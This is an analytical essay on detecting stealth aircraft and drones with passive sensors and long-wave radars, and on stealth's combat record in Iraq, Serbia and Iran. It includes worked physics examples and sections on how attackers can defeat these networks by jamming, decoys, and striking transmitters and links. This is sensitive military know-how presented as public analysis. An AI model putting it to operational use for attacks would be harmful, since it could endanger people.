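Unlike a radar, an infrared sensor has no pulse to time, and brightness is a poor guide because a weak source nearby can look the same as a strong one far away. A single sensor therefore gives direction but not distance, unless it moves and compares bearings over time. Two sensors can find the distance at once, by crossing their lines of sight. For an aircraft roughly opposite the midpoint between them, the uncertainty is

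ΔR ≈ R² Δθ / b

- ΔR is the uncertainty in distance.
- R is the distance to the aircraft.
- Δθ is the error in the angle between the two lines of sight, in radians.
- b is the baseline, the distance between the sensors.

With a baseline of 20 kilometres, an aircraft at 50 kilometres and an error of one milliradian (0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees),

ΔR ≈ 50² × 0.001 / 20 = 0.125 km

If each sensor has an independent angular error of one milliradian, the combined uncertainty in the aircraft's distance is about 0.18 kilometres at a range of 50 kilometres. The uncertainty grows with the square of the distance, so at 100 kilometres it is four times as large. If the aircraft is on the line through both sensors, the two lines of sight coincide and the sensors cannot determine its distance.

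Several aircraft at once can also produce false positions. If ten aircraft fly at about the same height, two sensors each measure ten bearings, and these can cross at up to a hundred points, ninety of them false. Adding a third sensor or comparing how the points move removes most of the false ones.

Weather limits infrared sensors much more than it limits most radars. Thick cloud hides the aircraft, and water vapour absorbs part of the radiation even in clear air. The sensors work best at high altitude, where the air is thin and dry and the target stands out against a cold sky. A sensor pointed downward has to distinguish the aircraft from warm ground and sunlit cloud.

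Field of view is also a constraint, because finer resolution narrows it. Suppose a detector is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. If each pixel covers one milliradian, the detector sees a square of sky about 57 degrees across. Optics that make each pixel's coverage ten times finer narrow the view to 5.7 degrees, so covering the same sky takes a hundred looks. At a tenth of a second per look, that takes ten seconds, during which a target moving at airliner speed flies 2.5 kilometres. Clark and Gunzinger expect defenders to get around this by using radio receivers with a wide view to find a possible target, then infrared sensors or narrow radar beams to locate it precisely enough for an attack.

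### Microphones against drones

Sound is of little use against a jet because it takes nine seconds to travel three kilometres, and in that time a jet at 900 kilometres an hour flies more than two kilometres. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia began to use against Ukraine in 2022, is a much easier target because it is loud and slow. At 180 kilometres an hour, it covers only about 450 metres in the same nine seconds.

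Ukraine's largest acoustic network is Sky Fortress. Petrov's *Ukraine conflict* describes the sensor as a box about 30 centimetres square and 5 deep, with an ordinary Android smartphone inside. The phone records continuously and sends its data over the mobile network to Virazh, the national air-defence command system. Software filters out other noise, and the system locates a drone using data from several sensors. A phone's timing is accurate enough because sound is slow. An error of ten milliseconds changes the measured path by only 3.4 metres, about the same as an error of ten nanoseconds for a radio signal.

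*Ukraine builds low-cost Sky Fortress to detect Russian Shahed drones* (Shevko, 2025) reports 9,500 microphones on poles about two metres high. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NSATU, NATO's assistance and training command for Ukraine, puts the number at about 14,000 and the cost at $400 to $1,000 each. If 14,000 sensors were spread evenly over Ukraine, they would stand about 6.5 kilometres apart, and every point on the ground would be within about five kilometres of one.

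Cost estimates differ. NSATU puts a network of 9,500 sensors at under $5 million, while Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system* quotes Tom Goffus, a NATO assistant secretary general, as saying that Ukraine is covering the whole country up to 1,000 metres for less than €50 million. The lower figure fits the price of the sensors alone. Even €50 million would buy only a handful of Patriot interceptor missiles, which NSATU prices at $4 million to $10 million each.

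The sensors send warnings and tracks to mobile teams with tablets and anti-aircraft guns. NSATU reports that the defenders stopped 80 of 84 drones in one attack. That 95 percent success rate is for the guns and sensors together, and there is no comparison with gunners working without the microphones. NSATU drafted the paper with the help of AI and relied on press reports, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It says that full national coverage still requires an expansion to about 12,500 sensors, but also that more than that number already exist.

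Other evidence suggests that the network is useful, though most of it comes from supporters. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* reports that Riki Ellison, founder of an American missile-defence advocacy group, said Sky Fortress detected most of the Russian attack drones. An engineer at the company told UNITED24 Media that NATO had committed funding for 15,000 newer sensors. In 2026 Unmanned Airspace cited several press reports that American forces were deploying Sky Map, the network's command software, at an air base in Saudi Arabia.

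Russia's simplest response is to fly the drones higher. Above 1,000 metres, they are outside the coverage Goffus described and harder for the gun teams to hit, although radars can detect them from further away. Public evidence does not show whether Russian planners have changed flight heights because of the microphones rather than the guns. Russia could also use quieter engines and propellers, or decoys that sound like the drones. NSATU says the network is vulnerable to decoys and cyberattacks.

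### What the aircraft can no longer use

A pilot facing radar has a receiver that warns when a beam strikes the aircraft and shows roughly where the radar is. The crew can then turn away, point a jammer at the radar or fire a missile that homes on its signal. A passive sensor transmits nothing for the receiver to detect, so the crew gets neither the warning nor the location. The burn-through equation also doesn't apply, because the defender has no echo for jamming to hide.

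Russia may also be looking for ways to exploit radar's old weakness with drones. Litnarovych describes an unconfirmed report of a unit, allegedly from a downed Shahed, that would let the drone home on radio emissions. Such a drone would threaten a radar, but it could not home on a microphone or an infrared camera.

The attacker can still look for the sensors in photographs and bomb them. According to Emmett, the Russians thought Ramona's fixed positions would make it vulnerable once NATO understood its importance, so the Czechs made Tamara mobile. Passive sensors also have to send their data somewhere. Buried cable emits no radio signal for the attacker to detect and is hard to jam, but the phones in Sky Fortress transmit over a public network that an attacker could disrupt.

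The silence may also end when the defender fires. If the missile needs radar guidance, the aircraft's receiver can detect the radar. An infrared-guided missile gives no such warning, so the crew has to notice the missile itself.

### The aircraft's replies

Most of the possible replies are adjustments, meaning new tactics or equipment that the owner can add to an existing aircraft.

| Reply | What it works against | Main limit | Kind of change |
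| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio silence | Emitter location | The crew loses its radar and most communications | Adjustment, if the aircraft can do its job in silence |
| Decoys that transmit | Emitter location | They must copy the aircraft's signals and movements | Adjustment |
| Low-emissivity coating | Infrared sensors | It reflects more sunlight and heat from the ground | Adjustment |
| Flares | Infrared missile seekers | They burn for seconds and do not hide the aircraft | Adjustment |
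| Laser against a seeker | Infrared missile seekers | The crew must detect the missile first | Adjustment |
| Cooler, shielded exhaust | Infrared sensors | Designers have to build it into the aircraft | New aircraft |
| Quieter or higher-flying drone | Microphones | A higher drone is easier for radar to see | Adjustment |

Radio silence is the cheapest response to passive sensing, but Emmett doubts that it is practical. He argues that an aircraft that emits nothing can hardly do anything useful. The F-117's silent missions over Iraq are a counterexample, but planners had chosen the targets and routes in advance. An aircraft that has to search for moving targets or take new orders in flight has more need to transmit. To stay silent, a Tornado crew that depended on radar to avoid hitting the ground would have had to fly higher or have another navigation system installed.

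Emmett's claim that nobody can jam a passive sensor also needs qualifying, because a jammer can hide another aircraft's weaker signal even though it gives away its own position. Clark and Gunzinger propose sending unmanned vehicles ahead to transmit low-power noise, dazzle infrared sensors with lasers and imitate real aircraft. They concede that existing American decoys are not agile or well connected enough to deceive the newer passive sensors for long. Better decoys would be variants of equipment that both sides already know, so this looks like the start of another cycle of measures and countermeasures.

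The laser confuses the missile's guidance by shining into its seeker. It is harder to classify because the hardware is new to an air force that has only used radio jammers, but the method is jamming in another waveband. By the standard applied to H2S, the laser is an adjustment. It has little effect on a distant search sensor whose position the crew does not know.

An aircraft has fewer ways to hide its heat. A coating that lowers emissivity (the radiation a surface gives off as a share of what a perfect radiator would give off at the same temperature) from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the radiation to a third. In air that absorbed nothing, this would cut the detection range to 58 percent, though reflected heat would undo some of the reduction. Cooling hot engine surfaces from 900 to 600 kelvins does more, cutting their radiation to a fifth and the range to 44 percent. But an air force cannot easily move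 the engines of an existing fighter deeper into its body. The B-2's designers placed the nozzles where an observer below cannot see them, and the F-22 has wide, flat nozzles that, according to Cadirci, reduce both its radar and its infrared signature.

Infrared sensing therefore comes closest to meeting the first two conditions for an exit, at least against conventional aircraft, whose owners would need new designs to hide much of the heat. Stealth aircraft renewed interest in infrared sensing, but it does less against them because their designers had already begun to hide the engines.

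## What is gained by separating transmitter from receiver, or by changing wavelength?

A radar echo gives the distance to the aircraft, which a single infrared sensor cannot measure, but it requires a transmitter. In a bistatic radar the transmitter and receiver are separate, often by tens of kilometres. A multistatic radar has several transmitters or several receivers.

How useful such a radar is depends on the task. Detecting an aircraft means establishing that something is there. Tracking it means measuring its position often and accurately enough to join the measurements into a path. Guiding a missile to it takes even more precision. A missile with its own seeker has to get close enough for the seeker to find the aircraft, and a missile without one has to pass within tens of metres of the aircraft. Reports of "counter-stealth" radars often treat detecting an aircraft as if it included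 tracking it and guiding a missile to it.

### Ellipses in place of circles

The echo time of an ordinary radar puts the aircraft somewhere on a circle around the radar. A bistatic receiver instead measures how much later the echo arrives than the signal that came straight from the transmitter. Multiplied by the speed of light, this delay gives the extra distance that the echo travelled:

L = R₁ + R₂ − b

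- L is the extra distance, which engineers call the bistatic range.
- R₁ is the distance from the transmitter to the aircraft.
- R₂ is the distance from the aircraft to the receiver.
- b is the baseline, the distance between transmitter and receiver.

With a baseline of 60 kilometres, an echo that arrives 133 millionths of a second after the direct signal has travelled 40 kilometres farther, so R₁ and R₂ add up to 100 kilometres. On a map, the points that fit this total form an ellipse 100 kilometres long and 80 wide, with the transmitter and receiver at its foci. To find the aircraft on the ellipse, the defender needs a bearing from the receiving antenna or a second ellipse from another transmitter or receiver.

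Separating the transmitter from the receiver changes R⁴ in the radar range equation to R₁² × R₂², where R₁ and R₂ are the target's distances from each. An aircraft 100 kilometres from the transmitter and 10 from the receiver returns as much power as one about 32 kilometres from an ordinary radar with the same equipment, if the radar cross section is the same. A few powerful transmitters well behind the front can serve many cheap receivers near it.

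Bistatic radar is usually proposed against stealth because a separate receiver may pick up the energy that a shaped aircraft reflects away from the transmitter. Any one receiver is unlikely to be in the right place, however, because the reflected beams are narrow. A flat panel one metre across reflects a 3.5-centimetre wave in a beam about two degrees wide, and about 10,000 such beams would be needed to cover every direction around the aircraft. As the aircraft moves, the beam sweeps over a given receiver within seconds. A handful of receivers will therefore get occasional detections, but tracking the aircraft this way requires many more receivers.

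It is also hard to predict what a given receiver will pick up. *Comparison of DVB-T Passive Radar Simulated and Measured Bistatic RCS Values* describes tests with a Pilatus PC-12, an ordinary single-engine aircraft, lit by a television transmitter. Simulated cross sections helped predict whether the radar would detect the aircraft, but agreed poorly with the measured values. The researchers attribute the mismatch mainly to unmodelled effects along the signal's path and the difficulty of extracting cross sections from the data.

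### A receiver that is hard to find

The receiver transmits nothing, so a missile that homes on radar signals can only hit the transmitter. The effect on jamming is less obvious. For an aircraft that carries its own jammer, the ratio of echo to jamming at the receiver is

S / N = P G σ / ( 4π J g R₁² )

This is the self-protection jamming equation from the first section, with the distance to the transmitter in place of the distance to the radar. R₂ drops out because the echo and the jamming travel the same path from the aircraft to the receiver, so moving the receiver does nothing by itself to defeat the jammer.

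Separating the receiver from the transmitter can reduce g, the gain of the jammer's antenna towards the receiver. A jammer crew that knows where the radar is can concentrate its power in that direction, perhaps a hundredfold. If the crew doesn't know where the receivers are, it has to spread the power in all directions, and the burn-through range becomes ten times as long.

The drawback of separating transmitter from receiver is that the defender has to run a network. If the clocks at the two sites disagree by a millionth of a second, the measured path is wrong by 300 metres. The receiver can use the transmitter's direct signal as its clock, unless a hill blocks that signal. If the transmitter sweeps a narrow beam across the sky, the receiver also has to cover the same patch at the right moment, which usually means forming several receiving beams at once.

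The receivers then have to share what they record. *Target Detection in Two-Channel Passive Radars with Inter-Receiver Collaboration (2025)* is about the load this puts on the links to a fusion centre, where a computer combines the measurements. For example, a receiver that takes 30 million samples a second on each of two channels, at 32 bits a sample, would produce about two gigabits a second. Sending only the strongest echoes would reduce this to very little, but would discard weak echoes that are detectable only when the centre combines data from several receivers.

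The centre also has to decide which echoes belong to the same aircraft. Crossed ellipses produce false positions, which engineers call ghost targets, just as crossed bearings do. They produce more of them because two ellipses can cross at two points. With one receiver and two transmitters, two aircraft can have up to eight possible positions.

### The shadow behind the aircraft

No shaping helps an aircraft when it is between the transmitter and receiver, because it blocks part of the wave and leaves a surprisingly strong disturbance. Forward-scatter radars look for this disturbance.

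Kabakchiev, Behar and colleagues (2021), in *FSR Systems for Detection of Air Objects Using Cosmic Radio Emissions*, derive its strength from Babinet's principle. Behind an opaque object, the wave equals the undisturbed wave minus the part that would have passed through the object's outline. The missing part spreads out exactly as if an opening of the same outline had sent it, with its sign reversed. Straight behind the aircraft, the contributions from every part of the outline arrive in step. For an outline of area A at a distance R, the missing wave Eₛ compares with the undisturbed wave E₀ as

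Eₛ / E₀ = A / (λR)

Radar cross section is 4πR² times the ratio of the scattered power to the incoming power, and power goes with the square of the wave's amplitude:

σ = 4πR² × A² / (λ²R²) = 4π A² / λ²

With an outline of 10 square metres and a wavelength of 0.3 metres, the radar cross-section σ is about 14,000 square metres. The formula is the same as for a flat plate facing the radar. It has no term for slope or coating, so a perfect absorber with the same outline would cast the same shadow. Kabakchiev and colleagues take this point from Ufimtsev, whose theory of how edges diffract waves helped designers calculate stealth shapes.

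But the shadow is narrow. Its width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the aircraft's length, which gives 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, for a ten-metre aircraft. If the aircraft crosses the line at 900 kilometres an hour, 20 kilometres from the receiver and much further from the transmitter, the shadow is 600 metres wide at the receiver and passes over it in 2.4 seconds.

The receiver also learns almost nothing about distance. Anywhere on the straight line between transmitter and receiver, R₁ and R₂ add up to b, so L is zero. The Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes, vanishes too. *The Use of the Reassignment Technique in the Time-Frequency Analysis* gives it as

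f = (2V/λ) cos α cos(β/2)

where V is the aircraft's speed, β the angle at the aircraft between the directions to transmitter and receiver, and α the angle between its path and the line that halves β. On the baseline β is 180 degrees, and the cosine of 90 degrees is zero. The echo therefore arrives at the same time and on the same frequency as the direct signal, which is far stronger. In the example above, the shadow changes the amplitude of the direct signal by about one part in 600.

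So forward scatter works as a tripwire that can detect an aircraft crossing it and help measure the aircraft's speed. Kabakchiev and colleagues expect defenders to use it alongside ordinary radars. A fence of ground stations also misses aircraft that fly high over it. If an aircraft is at 10,000 metres, midway between two stations 40 kilometres apart, the signal would have to bend by 53 degrees to reach the receiver, and the receiver would be far outside the aircraft's shadow.

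A transmitter in space avoids this, because its signal slopes down through every altitude. Kabakchiev and colleagues even consider using the Sun as the transmitter, and calculate that a receiver with a 1.3-metre dish could detect a medium-sized aircraft at 24 kilometres. They assume that the receiver removes the direct signal completely, and ignore processing losses. TweakTown's *Chinese scientists use Starlink satellite signals to detect stealth aircraft, drones*, relaying a South China Morning Post story, describes a test in which researchers detected a small commercial drone by the way it disturbed a signal from a Starlink internet satellite. The researchers chose the drone because its radar cross section resembled a stealth fighter's. That resemblance hardly matters in forward scatter, because a fighter has a much bigger outline.

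### Radar on borrowed signals

A passive radar gets its echoes from transmissions that somebody else makes anyway. It works in six steps:

1. One antenna points at the transmitter and records the direct signal, called the reference.
2. Another antenna points at the sky and records faint echoes, together with noise and some of the direct signal that leaks in.
3. The computer scales the reference to match the leakage and subtracts it.
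4. It shifts the reference by a trial delay, multiplies it by what remains of the second recording and adds up the result. The sum is large only if the delay matches that of an echo. This is correlation.
5. It repeats the sum for many trial Doppler shifts, because the echo of a moving aircraft has a slightly different frequency from the reference.
6. Any sum above a set threshold counts as a detection. The delay gives an ellipse, and the computer combines several ellipses or bearings into positions and tries to weed out the ghosts.

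Correlation can recover very weak echoes. *Early UAV Detection Using 5G NR LEO Downlinks for Passive ISAC* (Hamad, Zorba and colleagues, 2026) simulates a receiver that uses 5G phone signals from a satellite 600 kilometres up to detect a drone 5 to 8 kilometres away with a radar cross section of 0.1 square metres. In the simulation, the echo is more than a hundred thousand times weaker than the receiver's own noise. Adding up one second of the 18-megahertz signal strengthens the echo relative to the noise about 18 million times, as long as the receiver allows correctly for the drone's motion. A neural network selects which possible motions to test first, and the receiver reports a drone if the result exceeds a fixed threshold.

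The simulated receiver measured delay and Doppler correctly in 92.9 percent of 2,048 attempts. In 3,000 one-second recordings without a drone, it raised three false alarms, or about one every 17 minutes. But Hamad and colleagues steered the receiving antenna using the drone's true position, which a real defender would not know. The results therefore measure how well the receiver recognises an echo once the antenna points the right way. Searching the whole sky would take longer and give more false alarms.

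Satellite signals have another, less discussed drawback. The distance from the satellite to the aircraft hardly changes, so detection range from the receiver varies with the square root of the aircraft's radar cross section, whereas an ordinary radar's range varies with the fourth root. Making an aircraft a thousand times less reflective towards the receiver cuts this range to a thirty-second of its original value, while an ordinary radar's range falls to less than a fifth. If the simulated drone had a cross section of 0.005 square metres, the 8-kilometre detection range would shrink to 1.8 kilometres. Except in forward scatter, stealth may therefore work better against satellite-based passive radar than against the radars it was designed to evade.

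### What tests have measured

The best recent measurement comes from Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Spatiotemporal Hybrid Integration Algorithm for Airborne Target Detection and Localization*. They used one receiver at Xi'an Xianyang International Airport and signals from four GPS satellites to locate an airliner taking off about 4.1 kilometres away. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre. Combining all four links gave about twice the signal-to-noise ratio of the best single link. The estimated positions differed from those of an onboard recorder by 57 metres (root mean square).

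That is a real track, accurate enough to send a missile with a seeker towards the aircraft, but the aircraft was large, unstealthy and at very short range. Ranges of several tens of kilometres appear only in simulations, which assume radar cross sections of 10 and 50 square metres. From their measured run times, Xu and colleagues estimate that a full search of half a second of signal takes about 5,000 seconds, although a defender with faster hardware or a rough idea of where to look could shorten this a great deal. They also warn that when there are several aircraft, the method can match echoes from different ones and produce ghost targets, which their checks may not reject.

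Experiments with communication satellites are at an earlier stage. The German science news service idw describes a Fraunhofer test in a former basalt mine, where an excavator tipped rock into a pit to cause slides. Signals from large satellite constellations proved suitable for detecting them. Fraunhofer has since built a receiver that combines Starlink signals with those of television satellites. Fraunhofer FHR's *Remote Sensing and Target Acquisition Using Starlink Satellites* reports about 10,600 Starlink satellites by mid-2026, so whenever one sets, another rises. The system still has only one receiver, and the next step is to link several.

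Companies claim much more. Janes' *Hensoldt launches new passive deployable radar* reports that Twinvis, a passive radar made by the German company Hensoldt, can track up to 200 aircraft within 250 kilometres. C4ISRNET's *Stealthy no more?* (2019) describes how Hensoldt took Twinvis to the 2018 Berlin Air Show, hoping to track two American F-35 stealth fighters in flight. The jets did not fly during the show, so engineers set up the radar at a nearby horse farm and waited for word from the control tower. Hensoldt says the radar then tracked the departing jets for 150 kilometres.

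The obvious objection is that F-35s on peacetime flights carry small reflectors to make them visible to air traffic control. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Story Of A German Radar Vendor* (2019) says that these two did, and that they were also broadcasting their positions by transponder. Hensoldt replied that the reflectors made no difference at the frequencies it used. That is probably true, at least for the FM radio stations that Hensoldt said had helped it in Berlin, because their waves are about three metres long and the reflectors are too small to reflect much of them.

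The transponder is a bigger problem, because Hensoldt's engineers matched their own measurements against the positions that the jets broadcast. They also knew when the jets would take off. Following an aircraft under those conditions is much easier than finding one that arrives unannounced. C4ISRNET also reported that passive radar was not yet accurate enough to guide missiles, although it could send a heat-seeking missile close to its target.

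BAE Systems, a British arms company, announced a passive radar in November 2026. New Atlas' *New 'ghost radar' sees without being seen* reports the company's claims that the radar uses television, radio and mobile phone signals, fits in an ordinary SUV and measures an aircraft's distance, height, speed and heading. BAE also claims that it costs up to ten times less than comparable systems. TechRadar's *BAE Systems says its new 'ghost radar' piggybacks TV and radio signals* notes that BAE has disclosed no ranges, performance measurements or frequencies, and that trials with outside partners will not start until 2027. BAE's interest in the idea dates back to at least 2009, when Cadirci illustrated the company's Celldar network, which was based on mobile phone signals.

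### Longer waves

FM radio may have helped Hensoldt mainly because its waves are metres long, and not because the transmitter and receiver were separate. Waves of that length make an aircraft's shaping less effective in any radar, as the F-117's designers knew. A panel reflects a beam whose width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the panel's width, so longer waves spread over a wider angle and the panel has less control over where they go. The same rule sets the width of a radar's own beam, with the antenna in place of the panel.

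| Wavelength | Beam reflected by a one-metre panel | Example antenna | Antenna's beam | Width of that beam at 200 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 cm | 1.7° | 2 m wide | 0.9° | 3 km |
| 30 cm | 17° | 10 m wide | 1.7° | 6 km |
| 2 m | No beam: the panel scatters in nearly every direction | 20 m wide | 5.7° | 20 km |

Tail fins, wingtips and intakes can add to an aircraft's echo at metre wavelengths. A part about half a wavelength long returns a strong echo whatever its slope, because the current that the radar drives along it builds up, as it does in a strip of chaff. Coatings thin enough for an aircraft to carry do little to absorb these wavelengths.

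The last column shows the drawback for the defender. To get a one-degree beam at a two-metre wavelength, the antenna would have to be about 115 metres wide. A radar can locate an aircraft to within a fraction of its beam width by comparing the echo's strength as the beam sweeps past. If it can locate the aircraft to within a tenth of the beam width, the sideways error at 200 kilometres is still two kilometres. This is good enough for a rough track and for sending fighters in the right direction, but a missile without a seeker would miss. Height is usually even harder to measure, because long waves reflect off the ground and interfere with the direct echo.

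Metre-wave radars are more useful for pointing other sensors at the right part of the sky. If a more precise radar can spend all its time on a hundredth of the sky it normally searches, it collects up to a hundred times as much energy from the aircraft, and its detection range roughly triples. In the earlier worked example, the range would increase from 36 kilometres to at most about 114. However, the precise radar has to transmit, which warns the aircraft's crew.

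Aircraft designers can respond to metre-wave radar with large aircraft that have few small parts, such as the B-2, which has no tail fins and a wing that spans many metre-long waves. An air force cannot make that change to a small fighter it already owns, but it can jam the metre-wave band with existing kinds of equipment. A radar with a 20-metre antenna is also hard to hide or move.

### A laser in the missile

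Lidar works like radar but uses laser pulses, which have a much shorter wavelength than radio waves. On 18 September 2026 a team from a Chinese missile research academy published a study of a lidar sensitive enough to register single returning photons. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that, in a computer simulation, it could detect an F-35C at 61.5 kilometres on an ideal night and 27.7 kilometres by day, when sunlight makes the few returning photons harder to pick out. The laser's wavelength (1,064 nanometres), pulse energy (one millijoule) and optics width (100 millimetres) are all assumptions, and there is no public evidence of a flight test.

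The idea is plausible because a surface that is smooth to a radar wave is rough to light, so it scatters some of the laser back from almost any angle. The weak point is aiming such a narrow beam. Optics of that size could in principle keep it under a metre wide at 61.5 kilometres. Even if designers widened it to six metres, there would be about 30,000 places to point it in each square degree of sky. An infrared sensor that measured the target's direction to within a milliradian would cut this to about a hundred, and the lidar could then measure the distance, which the infrared sensor does not provide.

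The Chinese team wants to put the lidar in a missile, and even 27.7 kilometres would be more than enough range for a missile's final approach. Centrum.cz plays down the threat because an F-35C can fire its own missiles from more than 160 kilometres away, but that comparison suits a lidar on the ground or on a ship rather than one flying towards the aircraft. Getting the missile that close is harder, because another sensor has to find and track the aircraft well enough to guide it there.

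### How an attacker can respond

The transmitters are the easiest part to attack. A radar network's own transmitters reveal their positions when they emit, and television masts are tall, fixed and mapped. If only a few transmitters illuminate a region, bombing them makes every receiver there useless. Air forces already have the weapons to do this, so where transmitters are few, separating them from the receivers fails the first condition for an exit. Thousands of phone masts would cost much more to destroy, though many of them depend on a power grid that the attacker can also bomb.

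Satellites are harder to destroy in such numbers, but their owner, an American company in Starlink's case, can switch off service over a region. Their signals are also easy to jam. The signal from a one-watt jammer 100 kilometres away, with nothing in between, is about 250 times stronger at the receiver than the direct GPS signal. Such a jammer may disrupt a passive radar that uses GPS echoes and any network that relies on GPS for timing and has no good clocks of its own.

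An enemy can also attack the links between the receivers and the fusion centre, as in any network of passive sensors. The links could be buried cables, but the receivers would then be tied to fixed sites. If the links are cut, each receiver can still detect aircraft, but with only one ellipse and a rough bearing it may no longer be able to track them well enough to guide a missile.

Attackers can also make it harder for the centre to match echoes to targets by sending cheap drones that carry reflectors, since doubling the number of targets quadruples the possible pairings of echoes from two transmitters. More transmitters and more accurate bearings would rule out many of the false pairings, but the network has to do this before the aircraft has moved on.

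## How have stealth aircraft fared in war since 1991?

The physics predicts that a stealth aircraft will cross most of a defended area undetected and be in danger only for short periods, near particular radars. Since 1991 air forces have tested that prediction over Iraq, Serbia and Iran. In those wars, enemy fire is known to have brought down one crewed stealth aircraft, an F-117 over Serbia in 1999, and damaged an F-35 over Iran in 2026. Stealth may not be the only reason for the low losses, because other aircraft were jamming and bombing the same defences, and most conventional aircraft also returned.

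### Iraq, 1991

The United States sent 42 F-117s to the Gulf War. They flew about 1,300 combat sorties, all at night, and the Iraqis did not hit any of them. At the 2 percent loss rate over Hanoi in 1972, the United States would have lost 26 aircraft in that many sorties.

A run without losses does not mean that there was no risk. If every sortie carries the same chance p of a loss, the probability of flying n sorties without one is

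(1 − p)ⁿ

If each F-117 sortie had a 0.23 percent chance of ending in a loss, the chance of no losses in 1,300 sorties would be 5 percent. Flying that many without a loss is therefore good evidence that the risk per sortie was below about a quarter of one percent.

But losses were low across the whole coalition, which lost 38 fixed-wing aircraft in combat, or roughly one for every 1,800 combat sorties. At that rate, the expected loss among the F-117s would have been 0.7 of an aircraft, with about an even chance of losing none. The F-111F, a conventional bomber that also attacked at night with laser-guided bombs, flew about 2,400 sorties without a combat loss.

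The average slightly understates the F-117's performance, because planners sent it to the most heavily defended places. On 19 January, the third day of the war, they also sent more than seventy F-16s to targets around Baghdad in daylight. Iraqi missiles brought down two, close to 3 percent of the force, and the planners stopped sending large conventional raids to the centre of the city. The F-117s kept going there, but at night, when Iraqi gunners could not aim by eye, so stealth alone does not explain the difference in loss rates.

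Stealth also reduced the number of aircraft a raid needed. David Deptula, who helped plan the air campaign, gives the best-known comparison in *Effects-Based Operations* (2001). One attack near Basra used 41 aircraft against three aim points. Eight were bombers, and the rest were 21 fighters (most carrying anti-radar missiles), four aircraft that hunted missile batteries, five jamming aircraft and three drones meant to lure the Iraqis into switching on their radars. At about the same time, twenty F-117s set out to bomb 38 aim points.

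### What the auditors found

In *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, checked reports by the Defense Department, the Air Force and the manufacturer that 80 percent of the F-117's bombs had hit their targets. It found that about a third of the reported hits either lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, and put the hit rate between 41 and 60 percent. It also found no apparent link between an aircraft's cost and its performance in the war.

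The lower figure may be too low, because a reported hit without supporting evidence is not necessarily a miss. In Deptula's example, if each aim point got one bomb, the F-117s would have hit about 30 of the 38 at the official rate, and between 16 and 23 at the auditors' rates. Even 16 hits from twenty aircraft is roughly eleven times as many per aircraft as the Basra raid would have achieved if it had hit all three of its aim points.

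The audit damages the claim about accuracy much more than the claim about package size, because accuracy came mostly from laser guidance, which conventional bombers also had. F-117s did need fewer aircraft flying with them, but Deptula's comparison is flawed because he picked one raid with an unusually large escort and counted no support for the F-117s. Jamming aircraft supported some of their missions, and Army helicopters destroyed two Iraqi early-warning radar posts in the first minutes of the war.

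### Serbia, 27 March 1999

On the fourth night of NATO's air war over Kosovo, a Serbian missile battery west of Belgrade shot down an F-117 returning from a bombing mission. The aircraft crashed near the village of Buđanovci, and American helicopters rescued the pilot, Dale Zelko, a few hours later.

The battery used the S-125 Neva, a Soviet missile from the early 1960s that NATO calls the SA-3. The battery's P-18 search radar works at a wavelength of about two metres, at which shaping hides an aircraft less well. Its fire-control radar works at about three centimetres, the kind of wavelength Lockheed designed the F-117 to defeat.

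Most of the rest of the story comes from Zoltán Dani, who commanded the battery. By his account, the P-18 found the aircraft at about 25 kilometres. The crew then switched on the fire-control radar, failed twice to get a track, and succeeded on the third attempt, when the aircraft was about 13 kilometres away. They fired two missiles. Zelko also remembers two, one of which passed close to him without exploding.

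That range is plausible even if the aircraft's stealth was working. In the earlier example, cutting the radar cross section from 5 square metres to 0.005 reduced detection range by a factor of 5.6. A fire-control radar that can track the conventional aircraft at 80 kilometres would track the stealthy one at about 14. At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft crosses a circle of that radius in less than two minutes, even if it passes directly over the radar. The Serbs' main difficulty was having a battery near the flight path with its radar on during those two minutes.

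Dani says that his crews normally kept the fire-control radar on for no more than about twenty seconds at a time, and then moved the battery. They did this because anti-radar missiles follow the radar's signal. At twice the speed of sound, such a missile covers around 12 kilometres in twenty seconds, so one launched from further away would still be in flight when the signal disappeared. This discipline kept the battery alive, but it also meant that the crew had to know when to turn the radar on.

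American mistakes seem to have helped the Serbian battery. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), Benjamin Lambeth's study for the RAND research institute, collects the explanations for the F-117's loss then circulating among officers and in the press. These include reusing routes that F-117s had flown on earlier nights and failing to track where the battery had moved. Jamming aircraft were reportedly 80 to 100 miles away and badly aligned with the radars they were supposed to jam. According to some Serbian accounts, no jamming aircraft was flying, and observers near the Italian air base at Aviano had reported this.

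These are recollections and second-hand reports, and they do not all agree. Dani has credited changes to his search radar at some times and the opening of the F-117's bomb doors at others. Đorđe Aničić, another officer of the battery, kept a wartime diary and disputes parts of Dani's version, including who deserves the credit. The loss, its date and the type of missile are well established, but the modified radar, the number of attempts and the exact ranges are claims by a participant. A retired F-117 pilot has since said that a Serbian missile damaged a second aircraft a month later, but that also rests mainly on his own account.

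The shootdown shows that a well-led crew with forty-year-old technology could shoot down a stealth aircraft, but not that it could do so regularly. NATO flew about 38,000 sorties in the war and lost two crewed aircraft to enemy fire, the F-117 and an F-16. The Serbs reportedly launched more than 800 surface-to-air missiles, some of them at drones, or over 400 for each crewed aircraft they shot down. Over North Vietnam, the figure was about 48. Much of that difference was therefore due to NATO's jammers and anti-radar missiles, since most of its aircraft were conventional and the Serbs kept their radars off most of the time to protect their batteries.

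### Iran, June 2025

Israel opened its attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 with about 200 fighters, which used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026). Some of the targets were in Tehran, about 1,500 kilometres from Israel. Israel owned fewer than fifty F-35s at the time, so at least three quarters of the fighters were non-stealth F-15s and F-16s.

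Over twelve days Israel reported losing drones but no crewed aircraft. Iran claimed to have shot down several F-35s but produced no convincing wreckage. This is weak evidence about stealth, because Israel's conventional fighters survived as well. Israeli aircraft had struck Iran's best long-range missile batteries the previous October, and Israeli agents attacked other batteries from inside Iran on the opening night.

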